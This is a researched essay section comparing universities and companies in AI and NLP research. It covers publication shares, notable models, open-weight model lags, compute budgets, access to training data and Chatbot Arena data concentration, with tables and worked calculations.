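If company authors leave the ACL venues faster than university authors, the company share of papers in the ACL Anthology will fall even when companies write as much NLP research as before. Suppose a field publishes 200 papers a year, all at ACL venues, and 60 of them have company authors. If company teams then send half of their papers to machine learning conferences and university teams send a quarter of theirs, the ACL venues are left with 30 company papers out of 135, or 22%, although companies still write 30% of the field's papers.

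This could affect the recent figures. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the share of papers in NLP venues with a company author peaked in 2022 and was slightly lower by 2024. Jurgens did not separate authors by employer, so the study cannot show whether companies moved faster.

The share of papers with a company author has fallen at other conferences, however, since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) report this in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, which used language models to examine 56,800 papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS. The number of company papers could still have kept rising, because these conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. The study also covers all of machine learning, and the trend in NLP might be different.

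### Preprints from 2021 to 2025

Studying preprints avoids having to choose which conferences to include. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 papers from the AI category of the preprint archive arXiv. They used a language model to classify each paper by its authors' affiliations, using email addresses where the affiliations were unclear. Its classifications matched manual checks on 93 of 100 test papers.

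About a third of the papers remained unclassified, rising to 37% in 2025. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of these from each year by hand and divided the rest in the proportions they found. The shares below are based on their adjusted counts.

| Year | Preprints | Universities only | Companies only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,519 | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022 | 14,804 | 65% | 9% | 27% |
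| 2023 | 21,847 | 68% | 7% | 25% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 64% | 9% | 28% |

Companies took part in about 36% of the preprints in both 2021 and 2025, while the total number of preprints more than tripled. The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on a sample of 50, which could misstate the share of joint papers by 13 percentage points. For 2025, that error would be about five percentage points of all preprints, which is larger than any change in the table. The data therefore show no clear trend in the companies' share.

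In the unadjusted counts, joint papers fell from 30% of the classified papers in 2021 to 26% in 2025. Part of that drop comes from incomplete data for December 2025, when the program found only 12 joint papers among more than 3,000.

Joint work is slightly more common in language research than in neighbouring subjects. Of about 30,000 preprints that also belong to the computational linguistics category, at least 23% are joint, compared with 21% in computer vision and 20% in machine learning.

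Maganur and Kejriwal nevertheless conclude that something is suppressing collaboration between universities and companies. They compare the observed share of joint papers with the share expected if authors joined teams at random. If 80% of authors worked at universities and 20% at companies, a random team of five would include both with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ = 0.67.

An observed share of 23% would then give an index of 0.23 / 0.67 = 0.34. The actual index was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37, and between 0.33 and 0.47 after adjusting for unclassified papers.

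A low index is weak evidence of a barrier, because researchers don't choose co-authors at random. They mostly write with people in their own laboratory, so even two neighbouring universities with excellent relations would score well below 1. Changes in the index are more informative, and in computational linguistics it had no significant trend. Maganur and Kejriwal suggest that the cost of computing limits collaboration between universities and companies, but the index did not fall as models became more expensive.

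### Papers about language models

Several studies count only papers about large language models, and they seem to disagree about who leads. For *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched 77 computer science conferences and found 503 such papers in 2019 and 7,109 in 2024. In 2024, more than 60% of the papers at the main NLP conferences were about language models. Google ranked first or second among all institutions from 2019 to 2023, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were also near the top. By 2024, the leaders included Tsinghua, Zhejiang University, Nanyang Technological University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

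Xia and colleagues describe this as a change from company dominance to university leadership, but a ranking of institutions does not show each sector's share of publications. Google can publish more than any single university while universities together publish several times as much as all companies.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that Google and Microsoft published the most papers about large pretrained models, including those for images, ahead of Tsinghua, Meta and Stanford. But 611 academic institutions together published 4,851 papers (74%), while 163 companies published 1,425 (22%). The study assigns papers by their senior authors, so a paper by a company intern and a supervising professor would normally count as academic. Universities and companies averaged similar numbers of papers, 7.9 and 8.7 per institution, but output varied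 much more among companies.

In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2024), a study of 16,979 preprints, Rajiv Movva and colleagues found that companies' share of language-model papers had already fallen in 2023, mainly because Google and other large technology firms published less, while Asian universities published more. The lower output from the largest firms suggests that they had also changed what they published, since the rush of university researchers into the subject after ChatGPT could explain a smaller company share but not fewer company papers.

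Companies also write fewer of the most cited papers. Stanford HAI identified the 100 most cited AI publications for each year from 2021 to 2024. Companies alone wrote 17 of the 100 for 2021, 19 for 2022 and six for 2024. Google still contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so it wrote at least one of them with an institution that isn't a company. The 2024 list may change as citations accumulate.

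### Research that companies delay or withhold

In March 2023 OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, design, training data and amount of computation. OpenAI acknowledged the omissions in the report and cited competition and safety as the reasons, which is direct evidence of withholding. The company still published GPT-4's test results, and a study that counted the report as a paper would give it the same weight as a paper that explained how to build the model.

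Evidence about Google comes mostly from journalists' interviews. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff in February that they would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported further restrictions at Google DeepMind, the laboratory formed in 2023 from DeepMind and Google's Brain team. The laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. A current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the article.

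The *Financial Times* relied on unnamed staff and did not say how many papers were affected. Fortune (2026) reports that Zeki, a company that tracks AI researchers, links the stricter rules to people leaving DeepMind, but the link is based on timing.

If a laboratory that publishes 100 papers a year starts delaying all of them by six months, about 50 fewer appear in the first year, and then the number recovers. If it stops publishing them, the count stays lower. Either change would be hard to see in the totals if the company published less sensitive papers instead. Companies could therefore be holding back their most valuable methods even though their share of preprints has stayed steady.

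Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that publishing at leading AI conferences has also become less important to large companies as a way to gain citations and attention. A technical report on a company's website can reach most of the field within a day, without going through reviewers who could ask for missing details.

University and company researchers who publish at conferences have become more open about their methods. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers with public code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Companies disclose much less about the leading models. Stanford HAI reports that developers published no training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and released it as open source for only four.

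### Who builds notable models

Companies already held most benchmark records by 2022, and they now build nearly all the models on Epoch AI's list of notable systems. The latest full-year figures by sector are for 2025, from a version of the list dated 12 February 2026:

| Developer | Models in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 87 | 91.6% |
| Companies and universities jointly | 5 | 5.3% |
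| Universities | 1 | 1.1% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |

These include models for images, science and other purposes as well as language. OpenAI had 19 of them, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven. Our World in Data has since updated its copy of the list to 26 November 2026, but the figures for 2026 are still incomplete.

Earlier editions of Stanford's report show the rough trend. The 2023 edition counted 32 company models and three university models for 2022. The next edition counted 51 company models, 15 university models and 21 joint ones for 2023. The company share then rose to nearly 90% in 2024. The numbers are not consistent across years, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models and has changed its criteria. Its list now has at least 91 models for 2022, more than twice the 35 company and university models originally counted.

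Epoch AI lists only one university model for 2025, but it will probably add others, because some university models qualify only once they are highly cited, which can take years. Even if it added ten more university models and no company ones, companies would still have 87 of the 105 models, or 83%.

Epoch AI's 30% rule for joint work also hides some university involvement. In Stanford HAI's count by institution, Tsinghua University contributed to four notable models in 2025 and the University of Illinois to three. Since 2014, Stanford and Tsinghua have each contributed to 26 and Carnegie Mellon to 25, about as many as Alibaba (25) but far fewer than Google (191).

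Companies produce 92% of notable models and contribute to about 36% of AI preprints. Both figures can be true because training a leading model now takes a large organisation and a lot of money, while thousands of university papers can study the same model.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

People often confuse the division between companies and universities with the division between closed and open models. Users can download an open-weight model but can access a closed one only through its developer's servers. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code. "Fully open" is a clearer name for these, because many people call any downloadable model open source.

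Each level of access allows different research. With a closed model, a university group can study only its outputs. With the weights, the group can examine the calculations inside the network or retrain it for another purpose. It needs the training data to check whether the model solved a test question or was trained on the answer. It also needs the training code to rerun the process with one change and measure the effect.

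| Developer | Closed | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini | Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen, Amazon Ergo | SmolLM (Hugging Face) |
| Universities, nonprofits and public bodies | No prominent example | GLM-130B (Tsinghua, with the company Zhipu) | OLMo (Ai2), Apertus (Swiss public institutions), Marin (begun at Stanford) |

Nearly all the strongest open-weight models come from companies. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight releases has eight entries for 2023 and 2024, of which four are Meta's Llama models, two are from the French company Mistral and two are from DeepSeek in China. Of the ten entries from January 2025 to August 2026, nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. None of the 18 belongs to a university, although Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, grew out of Tsinghua University.

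The same company often releases both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched the closed GPT-5 two days later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. Google keeps Gemini closed and releases the weights of the smaller Gemma models. Alibaba is known for its open-weight Qwen models but sells access to Qwen3-Max only through its servers. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without public weights. Companies decide whether to publish weights for each model separately, so a university group whose work depends on a particular series risks the next release being closed.

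Downloadable models rarely come with everything needed to rebuild them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of 16 prominent open releases included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Some companies release part of their training data, as Nvidia does for its Nemotron models.

### OLMo 3 and Apertus

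Most of the best-known fully open models come from organizations other than companies. Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The release includes about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, the training code and copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, so researchers can see when it acquired an ability. Ai2 is a nonprofit, but several of the project's leaders were also professors at the University of Washington. A study that uses only the first affiliation on each paper could therefore assign the work to either institution.

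According to Stanford HAI, the updated OLMo 3.1 Think matches Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Ai2 produced version 3.1 by continuing the reinforcement learning of OLMo 3, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers, so Stanford HAI oversimplifies when it credits the result entirely to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. Matching Grok 4 on several benchmarks is a much weaker result than matching it overall, but it shows that a nonprofit can reproduce some results of a leading closed model within about half a year and publish the method.

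Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on a publicly funded supercomputer, and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers left out material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the owners opted out. Mozilla describes the release as complete, with weights, data and training code.

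The usual formula gives the computation for its pretraining:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about 20 times the figure for GPT-3 and slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴), which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026. Kimi is much better than the Swiss model at reasoning and programming, so computing power alone does not explain the difference. Kimi uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so the same number of operations can train a much larger network. Moonshot also put more effort into later training on difficult tasks. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵, is about ten times the figure for either Kimi or the Swiss model.

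### How far open-weight models are behind

The gap is usually measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines the lag as the number of days between each major open-weight model and the first publicly available closed model to reach its score. The scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time.

On 3 December 2026 the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

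The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and reached 93 days only because 29 more had passed. The lag also depends on which date counts as the model's release. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had offered the model through its own servers since 23 October and promised the weights for early November. Raschka's method would have given a lag of 52 days at the October launch.

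The lag at release has not narrowed steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Epoch AI uses its own index and averages over several months, so the result depends less on any single release. According to an analysis from May, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind on average since January 2026. The gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimated lag of any one model could be off by months because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range is 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, then a leading open-weight model, and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

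The size of the gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, and other groups have made their own:

| Date | What the tests cover | Open-weight models behind by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
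| September 2026 | Understanding photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General ability | 93 days (Kimi); 177 days (Ergo) | Raschka |

Open-weight models trail the leading models by more on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted in 2026, estimates the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident when the questions appear in web text. If makers of open-weight models do this more, public benchmarks make their models look closer to the leaders than they are. The private tests may also cover harder skills, and about 110 results are too few to tell these explanations apart.

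All these comparisons use the closed models that customers can buy. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, the gap in what each developer can build is larger than the gap between released products.

The lag mostly compares one group of companies with another, so it does not measure how far behind universities are. A university group with machines large enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro can download it and work with a model about three months behind the best one on sale. It would be much further behind if it had to pretrain its own model.

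## 2023 to 2026: who has the compute and the data

A group that wants to pretrain a model can work out beforehand how long its machines will need. As with GPT-3, training takes about six operations for every parameter and token. A server with eight H100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can sustain about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 40% of its theoretical maximum. For a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text, the total is

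6 × 1 billion × 20 billion = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations,

and the server finishes in about 10 hours. A model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the larger OLMo 3, needs 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations. The same server would take more than 11 years.

The larger run needs about 800,000 chip-hours, or a month on 1,100 chips. Using more chips shortens the run but does not lower its cost. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a typical rental price in 2025, the run costs about $2 million, compared with about $200 for the small model.

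### What each budget allows

| Research | Example | Operations | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Running 10 million tokens through a 7-billion-parameter model | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 44 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | Training the same model further on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 22 minutes |
| Small-scale pretraining | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 10 hours |
| Large-scale pretraining | 32 billion parameters, 6 trillion tokens | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | 11 years |
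| Frontier training | GPT-5, by Epoch AI's rough estimate | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 650 years |

In probing, researchers test what a model's internal vectors contain, for example by training a small classifier to predict a word's part of speech from them. This requires the model's weights but little computing, because running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A group with no GPUs can still evaluate a model by sending test questions to a company's server and paying for each token, although long tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) can cost far more than short questions.

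Fine-tuning adapts an existing model, so it can show how a model responds to new training but not how the original training shaped it. Researchers who want to study the original training need to pretrain several models that differ in one respect, such as the source of the text. Many university groups can do this with models of about a billion parameters, but few can afford to check whether the results also hold for a model a hundred times larger.

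The table leaves out memory, which can rule out an experiment that looks cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight standard H100s. The table also covers only one successful run, but developers do many trial runs first. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not produce a released model.

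### University hardware

The best-known survey of university hardware is *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). In April 2024, 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions reported what they could use for a single project. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents had four GPUs for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Only 10% had any access to H100s, then the newest type.

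Most respondents (85%) had no budget for cloud computing. Buying is cheaper than renting for a machine in constant use. A server with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, cost less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. But shared machines have queues. One respondent described waits of up to two or three days, and another said waits were much longer around deadlines. For 41% of respondents, the local cluster could not run one job across several servers, which limits the size of the models they can train.

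These limits match what the respondents did with their GPUs. Between 70% and 80% used them for work such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, and 57% analysed models. Only 17% pretrained models, all with under a billion parameters.

The respondents volunteered through social media and academic chat groups, and about 60% were doctoral students. People frustrated by a lack of computing resources may have been more likely to answer. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on the survey in November 2026 for the typical university researcher's share of GPUs.

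Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long such hardware would take to train known models. They timed a few training steps, tried different combinations of memory-saving methods, and extrapolated to a full run. The models included the Pythia series, each of which the nonprofit EleutherAI had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Four A100s | Eight H100s | Eight H100s, by the six-operations rule |
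|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 18 days | 4 days | 6.5 days |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 71 days | 15 days | 18 days |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 170 days | 32 days | 45 days |

The measured times are 20% to 40% shorter than the rule gives at 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so that speed is a somewhat low estimate for models of this size. But reaching the measured speeds takes expertise. With default settings, the smallest model in the table took 41 days on four A100s instead of 18.

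Universities could therefore pretrain larger models than many researchers assumed, if they were willing to occupy their machines for weeks. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field loses something when universities don't pretrain models, and give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text. Researchers at first credited CLIP's success mainly to its training objective. About three years passed before controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought.

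Universities also differ widely from one another. Allen and Taufer describe a US survey in which research spending at the 90th percentile of doctoral computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on shared national machines. Comparing universities with companies groups a department that has its own cluster with a college whose researchers share four gaming cards in a desktop.

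Some university researchers also use company machines. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), lists joint projects and student internships as ways to use clusters at Google, Meta and Nvidia. Interns can run experiments that their university could not support, but their access normally ends with the internship.

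### Why published papers show a smaller gap

The most direct comparison of universities and companies seems to contradict all this. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* draws on 6,517 papers about large pretrained models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and on a survey of 229 first authors. (It also gives a figure of 5,889 accepted papers; most of the difference is probably the 613 rejected or withdrawn papers it also examined.) Papers that used more computing power had more citations, but how much computing power a paper used did not depend strongly on whether its senior author worked at a university or a company.

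The median accepted paper used four GPUs, the same number as the typical respondent in the 2024 survey. The mean was 46 because a few projects used thousands. Papers on pretraining reported significantly more GPUs than papers on later training or on running models, but pretraining papers were only 13% of the total. Most published work needs few GPUs, including when company researchers do it.

Published papers leave out the projects where the gap in computing resources is widest. A university group that cannot pretrain a 100-billion-parameter model studies something else, and a company that does pretrain one may keep the details secret. Suppose a company team uses 20,000 chips for a product it never describes publicly and eight for a paper on evaluation, while a university team uses eight for a similar paper. The two teams would look equally equipped in the published record.

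Classifying papers as university or company work by their senior author narrows the measured difference further, because a professor's paper counts as university work even if a student trained the model on Google's machines. Companies still stood out at the high end when the researchers measured total processing speed instead of counting chips.

Only about 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used. For 140 papers, the researchers compared the published number with the first author's answer. Of these authors, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15% had used fewer. Some of the extra GPUs were used for experiments that did not appear in the paper.

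The same study links computing power to national funding, but the evidence is limited because only 15% of the papers named a funder's country and agency. Among papers with a known type of funder, 85% had government money and 29% had company money. Governments can support many papers without paying for anything as expensive as a frontier training run.

A newer study limited to NLP does find a difference in computing power between universities and companies. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL between 2020 and 2025. It multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest reported setup by the theoretical speed of each chip. Papers with company authors had faster setups, even after adjustment for year, conference and topic. The study counts any company author, so an intern's paper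 counts as a company paper, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

The speed of the median setup rose from 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is the theoretical maximum of four A100 GPUs. Newer chips account for much of the increase. Only 12% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count reported nine or more, so most NLP research still fits on one server.

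Chen, Bao and colleagues also found that computing power was much more concentrated than citations. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the fastest computing setups had 84% to 90% of the total reported speed, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic, team size and other factors, they found that a setup ten times faster was associated with a citation rank 3.5 percentage points higher. Adding computing power to their statistical model explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation between papers. When they ranked citations differently, the 3.5-point difference fell to 1.3 points and could have been due to chance.

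A university group can therefore write an influential paper with modest hardware. The figures cannot show how influential its work would have been with more hardware, because a group short of chips will choose questions it can study with the chips it has. They also leave out computing done elsewhere. A paper that tests GPT-5 through OpenAI's servers may report no GPUs, although its results depend on one of the largest training runs so far.

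### AI use inside the laboratories

Since 2025, companies have also spent heavily on running AI for their own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's own cost is lower because it pays only for the chips and electricity.

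Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, several times what a doctoral student costs a university. At that rate, 83 days of use would equal the $200,000 price of an eight-A100 server. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts use by the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day.

Fortune (2026) reported that median spending was just over $600 a day in mid-August, so it roughly quadrupled in about two months. That agrees with Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Useful work may not have risen as much as spending, since researchers may give agents tasks they would not have bothered to do themselves.

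The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, so part of the improvement may come from better choices. Some researchers also complained about the agents' research judgement.

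A university with enough money can buy as much work from the agents on sale as a company can, but it cannot buy unreleased models. A company's staff may use a new model for weeks or months before outsiders can, and the company may keep a stronger one for internal use. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 came from such a model. If better models speed up research, early access helps a company build the next model sooner and extend its lead.

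In a survey that OpenAI included in its post, the median respondent of 101 said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and the question covered agents in general, many of which universities can also use. The answers still show that people at the company now treat access to models as a substitute for colleagues. A university laboratory has less freedom to replace doctoral students with agents, because training students is part of its purpose.

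Insiders can also study scientific questions that outsiders cannot, such as how safety training changed a model or when in pretraining an ability appeared. Companies sometimes let outsiders test a model before its release, as OpenAI did with o3 in December 2024, but the companies choose the testers and set the terms. Anyone can study the development of fully open models such as OLMo 3, but these models are behind the frontier.

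### Web text, licences and paid annotation

Universities and companies once had more equal access to pretraining text than to any other resource. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has collected copies of web pages since 2008 and gives them away. GPT-3's training text came mainly from it, and a university could download the same pages. It was harder to remove duplicates, advertisements and other poor text from an archive of that size, which takes a lot of computing.

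Access to web text narrowed after ChatGPT's release. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to exclude, though crawlers can ignore it. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative examined about 14,000 websites whose text appears in widely used training collections. Within a year, owners had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a collection that Google made from Common Crawl. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was over 28%. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

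When a website restricts access to its text, academics lose more than large companies do. A company that copied the site in 2021 still has the old text, and a large company can pay for new text. Google agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for its users' posts, and News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Academics had used both Reddit and Twitter extensively as free sources of everyday language, but in 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data service, and Reddit cut off Pushshift, the archive through which many researchers obtained its posts.

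Copyright law gives universities one advantage, at least in Europe. Since 2019, EU law has let research organisations copy and analyse works they can lawfully access for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out, whereas commercial developers must respect opt-outs. However, the exception does not require websites to allow university crawlers or to provide data for free, and it does not settle whether a university may publish the data it collects.

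Large companies can also absorb legal risk that would ruin a research group. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Training after pretraining needs different data, such as good answers written by people and judgements of which of two answers is better. Companies pay contractors to produce it. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. Even at a dollar each, they would have cost more than most university research grants. The largest volunteer effort that year, OpenAssistant, gathered about 161,000 messages from more than 13,500 people.

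University groups cut costs by having a company's model write the training examples. In March 2023 a Stanford team used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500, then fine-tuned Meta's Llama on them to make a chatbot called Alpaca. This makes the university's model depend on a company's model in a new way, because it learns the company model's habits and mistakes. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models.

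### Conversations with users

Companies with popular chatbots can collect user messages at a scale nobody else can match. By July 2025, ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week. These messages show what people want from a model, and follow-up questions often show where an answer failed. Privacy settings and contracts limit which messages a company may train on, but it can still learn a lot from the rest about how people use the product.

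Researchers at Ai2 and several universities released WildChat in 2024 to supply such data openly. They offered free use of OpenAI's models to people who agreed to have their conversations published, and gathered a million conversations with about 2.5 million exchanges. In mid-2025, ChatGPT received 2.5 million messages about every 90 seconds. WildChat is large enough to study common requests and misuse, but it includes only people who were willing to have their chats made public.

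Chatbot Arena, which researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities launched in 2023, also collected conversations at scale. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to rank the models. Developers who run their own models for the site also receive data from it, because visitors' requests go to their servers.

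Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, estimated each developer's share of this data from the number of comparisons in which its models appeared. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of Ai2, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. Each request goes to two models, so the same request can count towards two developers' shares.

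The study identified several causes:

- Some companies tested many unreleased versions at once. Meta had 27 in the month before it released Llama 4.
- The site showed some developers' models more often. On their busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%.
- The site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely to be among the 205.
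- Developers whose models ran on another company's servers did not receive the requests directly, and could ask for only 20% of the data involving their models.

To test whether the data helps, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model the same amount of fine-tuning and varied only the share of Arena data. They compared the copies with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult requests from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

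| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's share of wins but slightly lowered its general knowledge. The model had learned to answer the kinds of requests that Arena visitors make. In January 2025, 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word, so a developer with a large sample from one month can prepare for the next.

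The site's operators, who had formed a company called LMArena shortly before the study appeared, disputed it. They said that any developer could submit versions for testing before release, and that those who submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also objected that the experiment measured the gain using a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, not votes on the site. They put the share of open models at 40.9%, compared with 8.9% in the study.

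That last disagreement is mostly about what counts as open. The 8.9% covers only models that the researchers class as fully open source. Adding their 29.7% for open-weight models such as Llama gives 38.6%, close to the operators' figure. The objection to the experiment is fair, since GPT-4o's preferences may differ from those of visitors, but it doesn't explain the unequal amounts of data. An equal right to submit models helps a company that trains dozens of versions more than a university that can afford to train only one.

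Many of the study's authors worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the site, and one worked at Ai2. They disclosed this. They had begun the study after noticing that the site seldom showed their own model. Their estimates rest partly on public records and partly on Cohere's own data, which outsiders cannot check.

LMArena has since published more of its data, including, in July 2025, about 140,000 conversations with votes. Such releases help universities most with questions that don't depend on the latest requests, such as how people judge answers. They are little help to a developer who wants to match a competitor's current knowledge of the site.

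### Public collections of text

Public pretraining datasets now nearly match what a well-funded nonprofit can use. Ai2 released Dolma, with 3 trillion tokens, in August 2023, and Hugging Face released FineWeb, with 15 trillion, in April 2024. Both consist largely of cleaned Common Crawl pages, so they save other groups most of the filtering but have the same copyright uncertainty as the original pages.

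In June 2025, EleutherAI and university partners published the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte dataset containing only text in the public domain or under open licences. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it that performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. It is less clear whether such text is sufficient for a much larger model, because developers of leading models now use far more text.

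### The American public resource

Governments have tried to narrow the computing gap with shared machines. The main American effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers access to government supercomputers and to machines and services that companies donate. By September 2026 it had supported about 900 research teams and educators, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center's announcement *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

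The number of teams is a poor measure of how much each could do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the NAIRR pilot's early capacity was equivalent to about 5,000 H100 chips. For comparison, it noted that Meta and Microsoft had each reportedly bought more than 150,000 by then. The pilot's chips were also spread over many systems that could not be used together on one model, and AI projects received only part of the systems' time.

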